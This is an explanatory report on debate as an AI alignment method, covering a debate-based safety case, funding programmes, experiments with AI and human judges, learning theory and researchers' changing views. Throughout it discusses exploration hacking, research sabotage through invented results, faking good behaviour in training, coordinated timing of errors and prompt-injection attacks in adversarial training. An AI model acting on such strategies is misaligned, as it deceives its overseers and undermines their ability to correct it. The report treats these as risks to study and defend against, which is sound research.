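Debate also suited the kind of evidence the team wanted, which it called an asymptotic guarantee. This is a proof that a system will meet some specification if its training has enough resources, such as good human data, time and network capacity. The team thought that it might learn too little about much stronger models from experiments on current ones, and that proving a whole neural network correct was probably unrealistic. A theorem about the best strategy in a debate game is a middle option between these two approaches.

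According to the agenda, theory predicted that obfuscated arguments would prevent existing forms of debate from leading to honesty. The team was relying on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished, to fix this. One reader said he didn't expect debate to work but that the subproblems would be useful anyway. Irving agreed that some of them didn't depend on debate.

### A safety case for an AI researcher

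*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan most fully. Earlier safety case sketches had argued that a model was too weak to do serious harm, or that other safeguards would contain it. Buhl and colleagues instead tried to show that a model capable of serious harm would not cause it.

The imagined system is a somewhat superhuman language model that an AI company uses for its own research. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. Given a question, such as how a program should store context, it runs for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. Each task would take a person one or two weeks. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as a paper with invented results that leads the company to trust an unsafe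 method.

Buhl and colleagues defined honesty as giving correct answers. This is simple to work with, but it counts an innocent mistake as dishonest. The company would have to defend four claims about the copy in the data centre:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the system is in use.
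4. The setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

#### Training has taught the system to play well

The company first needs a proof that good players can exist with realistic computing power. It then needs signs that training has settled, such as rewards that have stopped rising. The hard part is showing that training has settled on the best available play rather than something worse, and Buhl and colleagues had only weak evidence for this. Algorithms can quickly solve small games of a similar type whose moves fit in a table, but the possible arguments in a debate don't fit in one.

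They were most worried about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying behaviour that training would reinforce. Suppose Bob knows a decisive objection to Alice's false results but doesn't want people to learn about it. If he never raises it, he never earns a reward for it, so training can't make him raise it more often. Rewards level off, and the developers may think training has finished.

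Training can also fail to reward a behaviour because it is rare, even when the model isn't hiding anything. In the training experiment in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates per step for about 100 steps. An argument that a model uses in 1% of debates would appear about five times per step. One that it uses once in a million debates would appear about once in 2,000 steps, so most runs of this length would never reward it.

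One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't leaving better strategies unused. But the test can mislead if Bob is also holding back, which is possible because he may be a copy of the same model. A second test is to sample many answers from a weaker, trusted model and use the best ones to estimate how much a stronger model should have discovered. Researchers could also deliberately train models to hide their abilities and see which methods expose them. Buhl and colleagues also expected to need new ways of examining the network's internals, and called the lack of a reliable method a major gap.

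They were still optimistic, because the company would only have to show that the model wasn't passing up reward, not define or detect "scheming". Irving said that writing the sketch had made him think exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than he had believed. This encouraged him, because exploration hacking might be solvable. But the approach depends heavily on the reward being right, because a model that explores thoroughly will find any weakness in the judge sooner.

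#### Good play means correct answers

Nobody can check this claim directly, since debate is meant for answers that people can't check. Buhl and colleagues therefore compared debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each claim that isn't broken down further. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones and the splitting goes five levels deep, M needs 100,000 judgements. The company would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and then argue that M's answers are true.

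Their candidate for the proof was prover-estimator debate, which works only for arguments that survive small errors. The argument that M's answers are true has other gaps. A researcher's sense that one experiment is more promising than another may be correct but impossible to break into steps. A debater can also win with a false conclusion by changing the meaning of a term between subclaims, as OpenAI's players did with "the iceberg". Cross-examination catches this, but prover-estimator debate has no such check.

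The judge would usually be an AI model that predicts what people would say. It could predict their answers badly, or deliberately misrepresent them to help the debaters. The company would need evidence that the judge model wasn't capable of deliberate misrepresentation, which gets harder to provide as judge models improve.

#### People who are wrong in a consistent direction

Even a perfect prediction of human judgement includes human mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expected random mistakes to cancel out over many debates, but not systematic ones, which a debater can learn to exploit. They restricted the system to AI research partly because they expected less moral and emotional bias there, but they still expected reasoning errors. They suggested testing judges on mathematics, where the answers are known, but accepted that good results there might not carry over.

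Irving proposed assuming that people are wrong on some small share of questions, without knowing which ones. The protocol would then check whether the worst possible placement of those errors could change the conclusion, and report uncertainty if it could.

Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most of 99 papers support it, and people may misjudge up to 4% of them, or at most three papers. If people find that 66 papers support it, three errors can't overturn the majority. If they find that 51 do, two errors are enough to overturn it, and the protocol should decline to answer.

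This limits the damage even if no one locates the bias, but someone still has to choose the 4%. If people are too hopeful about new safety methods in general, they could misjudge half the papers on the subject. The reader who doubted debate also asked which errors would not count as systematic, given a detailed enough model of the judge. Irving acknowledged that his approach still needed a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming their errors are unbiased.

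#### Honesty persists in use

An AI system that behaves well in training may behave differently in deployment, either because the tasks are unfamiliar or because it only feigned good behaviour in training. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the system after it is deployed. Debates would assess every answer and action, and the company would regularly update the system using the results, so that it faced the same incentives in deployment as in training.

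To check the finished paper more thoroughly, a version of the model trained to assess papers would debate it several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every debate. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate, and errors are independent across debates, it has a 0.1% chance of passing three. But if the paper contains a kind of error that the judge consistently misses, it may pass all three as easily as one. Adding debates also makes good papers more likely to be rejected. A good paper that passes each debate 95% of the time would pass all three about 86% of the time, and all ten about 60% of the time if there were ten.

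Continued training corrects a bad habit only after the model has shown it. The company must be able to afford the damage done before the next update. With L for the most that one decision can cost, k for the number of decisions between updates, T for the total number of decisions and ε for the error rate that remains after training, the total loss grows no faster than a fixed multiple of

L k √T + L ε T

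When both parts are divided by T, the first shrinks towards zero as the system keeps working and learning, while the second stays at Lε per decision however long training continues. Continued training is therefore enough only if L, the loss from the worst single decision, is small.

#### The setting tolerates some errors

Since the company can't tell which errors remain, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every error is deliberate sabotage. They then ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would require. They leave the quantities as symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative.

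Suppose the system takes 2,000 actions in one run and one in 1,000 is bad, for an average of two bad actions per run. Suppose also that getting a false paper through takes ten bad actions, because the system has to fake data, adjust the code to match and survive the debates. An average run would then have too few bad actions to get one through. The same error rate is more dangerous if the system can release software directly to millions of computers, where one bad action may be enough to cause harm.

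| Setting | Error rate | Bad actions needed | Chance that a run contains enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline data centre | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | about 0.005% |
| Direct release of software | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | about 86% |
| Direct release of software | 1 in 200,000 | 1 | about 1% |

These probabilities assume that errors are independent, so they understate the risk from a system that chooses when to err. Such a system could keep to an average of two bad actions per run over 1,000 runs by taking none in 800 runs and ten in each of the other 200. The company therefore needs a limit that holds within each run, not just on average. Resetting the data centre makes coordination between runs harder, but copies of the same model might make the same choice without communicating.

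Some harmful choices may not count as errors. If a hundred experimental designs would answer a question equally well, a system could always pick the one that favours a particular conclusion without writing anything false. Pfau and Irving proposed "unexploitable search", which would force the system to choose randomly among equally good answers, but had not developed it into a working method.

Low-stakes settings can still be important. Buhl and colleagues hoped that a company could use a carefully confined system to work out how to align later systems that it couldn't confine. They also suggested ideas for riskier settings, such as generating many candidate actions and debating them before taking any. But they concluded that their argument was "not strong with current techniques". The sketch listed conditions a company must meet to rely on debate, and no company could meet them in 2025.

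### The Alignment Project

The institute's team was too small to fill all these gaps, so in the summer of 2025 it launched the Alignment Project to pay others to work on them. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a £15 million fund. According to *The Alignment Project*, the government's page for applicants, grants would typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. The page also lists backers, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Successful applicants could also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers.

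This was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on comparable technical work the year before. Total funding had reached £27 million by the time the institute announced its first 60 projects in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Sequent, which Irving and Pfau left the institute to help found in 2026, puts the final figure at £30 million.

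The fund covered alignment in general, but its research priorities included work on debate. One priority was a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could win, which would finally let researchers measure the danger that Barnes and Christiano had described. Anthropic was among the fund's backers, but this does not show that it planned to train its models with debate.

The debate project most clearly linked to the fund came from Arcadia Impact, a London organisation. Draganov and Robertson explain in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* that Arcadia's alignment team began with an application to the Alignment Project for money to hire researchers to work with the institute's staff. The team grew to eight people, who worked closely with members of the institute's Alignment Team.

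### Best-of-N as a rehearsal for training

*Debate with self play best of n optimization* (Gould et al., 2026) reported Arcadia Alignment's first result on scalable oversight. The team names its mentors only as Simon and Jacob, probably Simon Marshall and Jacob Pfau. *UK AISI Alignment Team* (Hilton, 2025) lists both as authors on the institute's debate posts.

The study examined whether researchers could predict how a debate game would behave in training without running the training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Like training, this favours answers that the judge scores highly, but it doesn't change the model. Researchers can increase the selection pressure on Alice or Bob separately by raising the number of answers each can choose from.

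For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker Qwen model judged the results, giving the probability that it would answer "yes, this is correct". The team could then calculate the effect of different amounts of selection from the same collection. If an answer has rank r among N, with the best at rank N, the chance that best-of-n selects it is

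(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The judge's favourite among 50 answers therefore has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw, about 18% with ten draws and about 33% with 20.

A critic can change which answer scores highest. Suppose the judge alone gives a wrong program 0.9 and a correct one 0.7. Bob, the critic, finds an input on which the wrong program fails, which lowers its score to 0.1. His best attack on the correct program lowers its score only to 0.6, so selection now favours the correct program.

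The team used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. It picked questions that Sonnet got right between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

- **Programming.** When Alice optimised against the judge alone, she won more often and her accuracy fell. A critic prevented this, and a reply from Alice helped further.
- **Puzzles.** Optimising against the judge alone already raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the reply added more.
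- **Lean proofs.** A critic helped, but adding a reply lowered accuracy. Giving Alice more room to think worked better than debate.

Choosing Bob's most damaging critiques made no clear difference overall, but it helped on five of the ten programming questions, where a stronger Bob could work out a specific input that broke the program. On another question, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and choosing among them made the result worse. A follow-up in the comments suggested that extra critiques helped mostly because the judge's scores averaged out over more of them.

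This is useful evidence that a critic can protect a weak judge, but only weak evidence against training the critic. DeepMind's researchers thought reward hacking spread when a model learned a trick on one question and used it on the next, which can't happen with best-of-N because it treats each question separately. The debaters also had no private reasoning, so Bob often listed flaws before finding that they weren't real. By the time he reached a real one, the judge had reason to distrust him.

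The rehearsal cost about $500 per question for Sonnet's writing, or some $14,000 for 28 questions, whereas Wells and colleagues estimated about $250 for one training run with a much smaller model. The rehearsal's advantage is that outsiders can try it on commercial models they can't train.

### People who changed their minds

The agenda also asked for experiments with human judges. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published a large one, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The authors don't work at the institute and declared other funding, mainly from a Brazilian research centre and the Kairos Pathfinder Program, but they cited the Alignment Project's priorities as a reason to test groups of judges.

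The researchers recruited 507 people online and wrote 100 pairs of specific claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants in each condition started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person chose between the two claims in a pair, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, people questioned a single adviser who defended either the true or the false claim.

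Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With the single adviser, accuracy was roughly unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges who had read a debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards produced no further gain in accuracy.

The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy is poor. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. With two options, guessing would get about 46 right, so the final result is hard to distinguish from chance. OpenAI's human experiments had aimed for over 90% accuracy. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser group, which left it more room to improve. Participants who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time. A developer could keep only these confident verdicts,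 but that would discard nearly three-quarters of all verdicts.

The claim in the title about AI judges is too strong. The results varied greatly between models:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
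| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models already knew the answers, so they had little to gain from debate. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the topic, to make them more like the human participants. With this instruction, debate clearly helped GPT-4o, by about seven points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by about ten. But unlike a person who really believes something false, a model told to answer from a mistaken point of view and also to change its mind if the argument is good enough may just be guessing which instruction matters more.

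The panels of AI judges are more relevant to systematic error. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Discussion improved the accuracy of seven-judge panels with different models and personas from 58.3% to 64.3%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them doesn't correct a shared bias. Enlarging the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

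### Can debaters learn what the judge will accept?

The safety case needs a reason to expect training to produce good play, but most debate theory describes only what good play looks like. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) studies how that play is learned. The paper has at most an indirect connection to the institute. It lists no Alignment Project grant, though ARIA, one of the Project's backers, supports Pathak.

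Lechner and colleagues model two debaters who face a series of questions without knowing how the judge decides. After each debate, the debaters see the verdict but never the true answer. The researchers count how often the answer proposed by Alice, one of the debaters, is wrong.

They first showed that Bob's goal needs careful definition. Suppose Alice can support her answer with either a conclusive argument, which leads the judge to rule correctly whatever Bob says, or an inconclusive one, where the judge believes Bob. If Bob only wants to minimise his worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, including agreeing with everything Alice says, because he always loses to a perfect Alice. If he does agree with everything, Alice has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, and she never changes either because she keeps winning.

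The solution is to measure Bob's regret, which counts only the debates he lost but could have won. If Bob minimises regret, he always objects, and Alice finds the right answer after at most 1.5 mistakes on average. In general, the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. This particular failure may matter little in practice, because DeepMind's training rewarded Bob for the debates he won, and he soon learned to object to nearly everything.

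Lechner and colleagues also constructed a case in which opposed debaters can get half the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers explore cooperative training. However, their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and debate was meant to solve the problem of how to give AI systems that goal.

Their result on unreliable judges is more worrying for the safety case. Let d be the number of mistakes the best learner might make with a perfect judge, and k the number of wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except for k false ones, the number of mistakes is roughly k plus some smaller terms. In the hardest debate problems, the number grows in proportion to k × d. Ignoring constant factors, if d = 20 and k = 100, the learner makes about 2,000 mistakes instead of about 165.

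These are constructed worst cases, and judging errors may do much less harm in real debates. But Buhl and colleagues had expected random human errors to cancel out during training, and in one of Lechner and colleagues' examples even randomly placed wrong verdicts cause more than one mistake each, on average. A company relying on the safety case would therefore have to measure both how often its judge is wrong and how those errors affect what the model learns.

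## The 2026 departures and what the researchers came to believe

In May 2026, a year after the UK AI Security Institute published its alignment agenda, Irving announced that he was leaving the institute. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he would move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a nonprofit for alignment research. He later told 80,000 Hours that the move was better for his partner, and that he could do his work only in London or the Bay Area. He called the institute his favourite job so far and stayed on as an adviser.

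Nothing in his account suggests that he left because of debate, and he was spending less time on it by then. When he started, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases. By the end, only about 20% concerned alignment, and he spread the rest across most of the institute's research teams.

He had changed his mind about where safety research should happen. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety work he would want to do belonged inside an AI company, and that he was setting it aside to advise on policy. In 2026 he called this "a bad take". He now thought the companies' safety teams had settled on a narrow set of strategies, partly through groupthink, and that independent organisations could try others. But he still thought companies were the easiest place to do full-scale reinforcement learning, which training a frontier model through debate would require.

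### From Sequent to Resolution

In June 2026, Irving and six co-founders launched a nonprofit called Sequent. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from the institute's Alignment Team. The other four came from Timaeus, a research group that studies AI safety using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Other researchers from both groups also joined Sequent.

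Two weeks later they changed the name to Resolution. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend had launched a company called Sequent about a month before they launched theirs.

Resolution's founders argued that the AI companies' experiments were unlikely to show in advance that a superintelligent system would behave well. They wanted "principled reasons" to expect that good behaviour in tests would carry over to situations that people can't control. They planned to raise an initial $100–150 million and to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

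In July, Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, would fund Resolution. Resolution said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving called the grant its largest ever for AI safety. It is several times the size of the Alignment Project, which had funded work at dozens of institutions.

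Debate is only a small part of the plan. The founders listed five areas of research:

| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Debate, amplification and related methods, studied through complexity theory and experiments |
| Learning theory | What neural networks learn, and at what point in training |
| Heuristic arguments | What a model knows, and how likely it is to do something rare |
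| Game theory | How to design incentives, and how AI agents reason about each other |
| Personas | Traits that models tend to acquire together |

They did not think any one approach was highly likely to succeed alone, but they hoped partial success in one area could fill a gap in another. For example, debate could supply rewards for tasks that people can't check, but it works poorly when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. If learning theory could predict which heuristics a model will learn, researchers might be able to tell in advance which arguments the debaters can check.

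The founders also plan to use AI heavily in their own research. They expect theory to be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. Such checking could have helped with prover-estimator debate, where the error in the main theorem went uncorrected for about a year. It would help less with Barnes's question of whether honest arguments are stable enough in practice for the theorem to apply.

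Resolution does not plan any large training runs. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hoped to show, in theory or in small experiments, that one algorithm overcomes a particular obstacle and another doesn't. AI companies could then try the better one on their own systems. He was in much the same position at the institute.

The founders considered joining a company instead. They decided against it partly because they might find only obstacles, and they thought it would be easier to say so loudly from outside. They also worried that urgent work on current models would pull them away from longer-term research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the new organisation and its independence in *Import AI 461*, though he did not comment on debate in particular.

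### What the institute kept

The institute kept an alignment programme, but it is unclear how much of its debate work continued. In February 2026, the UK government announced the Alignment Project's first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the fund. The government planned a second round, expected in the summer according to the institute's *Our priority research areas*.

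In a later notice on *The Alignment Project*, the institute said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The departures may have contributed, but so may funding or a change in priorities.

*Current openings at AI Security Institute* still listed an Alignment department after the departures. It was looking for someone to lead work on understanding and reducing the risks from AI agents. None of the eight job titles on the list mentions debate, but this is weak evidence, since vacancies don't show what existing staff are working on. The institute also has an alignment red team, which looks for bad behaviour in existing models. *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, a page from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists Robert Kirk as the team's acting lead. Red-teaming can show that a model is untrustworthy,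 but it does not provide the better training signal that debate was meant to supply.

### An equilibrium that training can reach

Resolution's founders gave debate as an example of a method that needs help from another field. A proof that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium has no practical use if training never gets the debaters to that equilibrium.

This can happen even in a simple game. Suppose Alice chooses a number *x* and Bob chooses a number *y*. Alice's reward is *xy* and Bob's is −*xy*. The only equilibrium is *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, because if either number is not zero, the other player can gain by changing theirs.

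Now suppose each player learns by moving their number a little in whichever direction would raise their reward. With a step size of η, the updates are

x_new = x + ηy

y_new = y − ηx

The squared distance from the equilibrium was x² + y². After the update it is

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

So every step takes the players further from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, they are about 64% further away after 100 steps than at the start. If Bob instead waits to see Alice's new number before changing his, they circle the equilibrium without drifting away, but they still don't reach it. The two cases have the same game and equilibrium and differ only in the learning rule.

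Debates are much more complicated than this, and the evidence from them is mixed. Guan and Hou's prover-estimator agents did not reliably settle on honest play. DeepMind's researchers saw no clear cycles in the training runs they published in August 2026, but their game had only one solution and one critique. Even without cycling, training can miss an equilibrium, for example if Bob never tries the objection that would win.

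The founders hope that learning theory and game theory can predict which equilibria a given kind of training will reach. They want to prove that a method such as debate is safe under certain assumptions about training, then use experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. They accept that nobody has an asymptotic guarantee for neural networks, and they don't aim to prove one. Anyone relying on the result would still have to judge whether real training is close enough to the assumptions.

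### Irving's views in 2026

Irving gave his fullest recent account of debate in the 80,000 Hours interview with Reed (2026), recorded on 29 June. He was much less confident than he had been in 2018. He had fully understood obfuscated arguments only a couple of years earlier, and now said that "we don't have a good solution to this problem".

In his explanation, a model may be good at finding evidence for a claim and bad at finding evidence against it, even when the evidence against it is decisive. The false claim then wins by default. He thought this could also affect amplification and constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge outputs against written principles. He wasn't certain developers would run into the problem, but he thought there was a good chance of it once models became too capable for people to supervise reliably.

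A year earlier, Irving had helped to publish prover-estimator debate, which was designed for this problem. His later view is consistent with that work, because the protocol stops obfuscated arguments from earning a reward but also rejects honest arguments that depend on every step being right. He left open the possibility that another protocol would avoid the problem.

His other concern was that current models aren't good enough at debating. He said they can argue for only a couple of turns before their accuracy decays, whereas people can debate for hours and make dozens or even hundreds of points. The published experiments partly support him. DeepMind's 2024 study and the one by Elasky and colleagues found little or no benefit from further rounds, which is a weaker result than a fall in accuracy.

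Irving concluded that current experiments don't yet test the kind of model that debate is meant for. If he is right, results with today's models, good or disappointing, are weak evidence about debate. His remaining hope for debate is therefore difficult to test, which helps explain why he puts so much effort into theory.

#### Scalable oversight with two other bets

Irving said the approach most likely to work was a combination of scalable oversight, learning theory and personas. He said he had thought less about the last two at OpenAI, particularly about how the path training takes can determine what the final model is like.

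A persona in this sense is a set of traits that tend to go together. Researchers found that when they trained a model to write insecure code without pointing out the flaws, it also began to praise dictators. Good traits can spread in the same way. Irving hopes that understanding how these traits are connected would let researchers preserve the good ones as a model becomes much more capable than people.

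This brings him slightly closer to the view he attributes to Amodei, that a model trained on enough good behaviour will keep behaving well, though he still thinks AI companies rely on this too much. He also warned that heavy training can disturb the connections between traits. In one study at the institute, training models to be consistent accidentally made their written reasoning less legible. He said a separate paper had corrected this with a lighter kind of training. Debate would also put strong pressure on a model, so it might damage the good traits Irving wants to preserve.

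He also worries about how companies will choose between methods. They can improve a model's abilities by trial and error because mistakes are easy to see. During AlphaGo's development, he said, the program reached an apparently superhuman rating by playing itself, then lost badly to a person, and its developers fixed the problem. Developers will eventually notice if a scalable oversight method makes a model weak, but if it makes a superintelligent model dishonest, they may not get a chance to fix it.

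#### Another Lyndon Johnson

Irving still believes in the intuition behind debate. In the interview he gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader could choose when the US Senate voted. Johnson would wait until enough of his opponents had left the chamber, then call the vote. Irving thought that a second Johnson on the other side could have stopped this by telling everyone what the first was doing. He made the same point about Robert Moses, the New York official who gained power by hiding clauses in bills that legislators passed without noticing them.

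Debate works best in cases like these, where anyone can recognise the trick once an opponent points it out. An obfuscated argument is more like a bill so hard to understand that even its author can't find the harmful clause, so an opponent as skilled as Moses would be much less help.

### Barnes and Pfau on what would change their minds

Barnes has become more open to the idea that obfuscated arguments may be avoidable. In an undated comment, probably from 2024, she suggested that researchers might be able to show that they are possible only in particular circumstances. An obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many separate steps. This is easy when the claim is that a large number has no factors, but she thought it might often be difficult, and that people might be able to tell when it was. She proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument about a primality test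 to find out what the obstacles are.

She also saw a problem with this idea. The best justification for much of what a model knows is that it worked on many examples in training. Christiano's example was a model that learns to translate between two languages without seeing a translated sentence. It may be right about what a sentence means but have no short argument for it. Barnes thought that even in this case a dishonest debater might struggle to invent a false translation without soon contradicting itself.

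In mid-2025, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of prover-estimator debate, she said it was "definitely plausible" that her recipe for building an obfuscated argument for any claim might fail, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. This softened the 2020 position on the recipe, but she didn't think the new theorem should substantially change anyone's view of the problem.

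She was more excited about experiments that would make debate work in practice than about pure theory, though she thought a mixture of the two could help. Resolution's founders give theory more weight, writing in their launch post that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments".

#### Fewer debates, judged more carefully

Barnes wanted well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and she still held to the standard she had used at OpenAI, that verdicts should be very reliable. She pointed out that testing for a statistically significant gain over a baseline takes many examples, so each one has to be inexpensive and shallow.

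If judges are right 60% of the time without debate and 65% with it, researchers would need nearly 1,500 debates in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If they instead require a protocol to be right at least 90% of the time, 20 debates can be enough to reject a bad one. A protocol that is right 70% of the time has less than a 4% chance of getting 18 or more of the 20 right. With so few debates, researchers can spend hours on each one and find out why the judge was wrong.

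Her standard suits the search for obfuscated arguments, because a debater might need time and practice to construct one. It is less useful for deciding whether to use debate in training, where a judge who makes many mistakes can still give a better reward than the available alternative.

Irving agreed with Barnes's standard. He said he had made the same point to Pfau a few weeks earlier, when explaining how Barnes's OpenAI experiments differed from later ones. He suggested that Barnes and Pfau discuss how to design new experiments with people, and Barnes agreed.

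#### Pfau's question about cost

Pfau thought debate might matter for a different reason. He expected language models to keep applying what they learn from checkable tasks to less clear-cut questions, such as which experiment to run next. Debate could make their answers more reliable, so he thought its practical value depended on how much training that extra reliability would require. Even without the collapse in good behaviour that Irving fears, a company that already gets useful answers might still choose debate if it improved them without too much extra training.

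He also thought the new theorem should significantly change the views of most people who knew about obfuscated arguments. He thought one reason for Barnes's doubts might be that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable opponent exists, which may be too weak to matter in practice. But her objection was about completeness.

Pfau suggested testing how often honest debaters can find stable arguments by using questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. For example, the question might be whether a book uses the intermediate value theorem to prove that every polynomial of odd degree has a real root. A dishonest debater could describe another correct proof, in which the complex roots come in pairs, so at least one root must be real.

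Both proofs work, so checking the mathematics doesn't settle the question. The debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural in a book of that kind, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for this would look like. Questions about research often depend on similar judgements of taste. Pfau later signed Resolution's launch post with the other founders, but a joint post doesn't show whether he still held these views.

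### Shah and Christiano

Rohin Shah wrote a 2022 post with Irving and co-authored DeepMind's August 2026 study. Both treat debate as worth pursuing in some form, but they are joint statements, so neither shows what Shah alone thinks of debate.

Shah and Irving disagree about how dangerous advanced models are likely to be. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Reed described Shah's argument that developers will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for a model to learn that taking over the world is a good strategy. Irving called this "a completely wrong argument". He said that a plan lasting several years can consist of tasks that each take less than a week, and that a model good at planning and correcting its mistakes might be able to combine them. The disagreement affects how urgently they think alignment needs solving, but it doesn't bear directly on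 whether debate works.

Christiano concluded in December 2020 that the original hope for debate was too optimistic. Language models could not yet hold a useful debate, and most of the theory and all of the training experiments came later, so this conclusion is a poor guide to what he believes in 2026. His career is also a poor guide, since people join and leave organisations for many reasons. For example, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* states that the team's researchers, who study how idealised agents reason, did not mean their decision to join Irving's organisation as an endorsement of all its other work.

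## Whether any laboratory used debate in production training

As of early December 2026, no known public document or statement by a named employee shows that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic trained a released model through debate. Google DeepMind has come closest, with a plan in 2025 and research training runs in 2026. But AI companies disclose little about how they train models, so one could have used debate without outsiders knowing.

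### What the companies disclose

Most public information about production training comes from technical reports and system cards, which are documents that companies publish with a model to describe its behaviour, tests and safeguards. Both contain far more about what a model does than about how it was rewarded during training.

| Company | Disclosed sources of reward | Documented work on debate |
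|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unspecified grading, with penalties for cheating | Proposal in 2018, human debates in 2019–2020 |
| Google DeepMind | Checks by programs and judgements by language models | Theory from 2023, inference-time tests in 2024, a plan in 2025, research training in 2026 |
| Anthropic | A model's judgements, guided by written principles | Research training in 2023 |

#### OpenAI

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that its reasoning models learn to work through a problem before answering "through reinforcement learning". OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5.6. This wording does not show whether the reward came from a program, a human rater, an AI judge or a debate.

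In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI credited Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in its grading during reinforcement learning, and said that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. These passages don't explain who or what does the grading.

OpenAI trained Astra against a different kind of opponent, an automated attacker called GPT-Red. It tries to make the model follow malicious instructions, for example by planting them in material the model reads while working for a user. Astra learned to resist these attacks and still finish its task. In OpenAI's tests, the share of planted instructions that its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

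This is adversarial training in a released model, not debate. GPT-Red tries to make Astra misbehave, whereas a debater tries to convince a judge that an answer is wrong. An attacker like GPT-Red therefore doesn't help a judge who can't tell whether Astra's answer is correct.

#### Google DeepMind

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes a focus on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards". Generative rewards come from a language model that writes out its assessment. The section on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, doesn't mention debate or an opponent. But a judge's verdict on a debate would also count as a model-based generative reward, so the phrase doesn't rule out debate.

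The company's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is much clearer about debate. It set an ambitious goal for what it called amplified oversight, which was to provide feedback as good as a person could give if they understood every reason behind an AI system's answer and had unlimited time to think about it. Of the methods for achieving this, Shah, Irpan and colleagues planned to "focus our work most heavily on debate".

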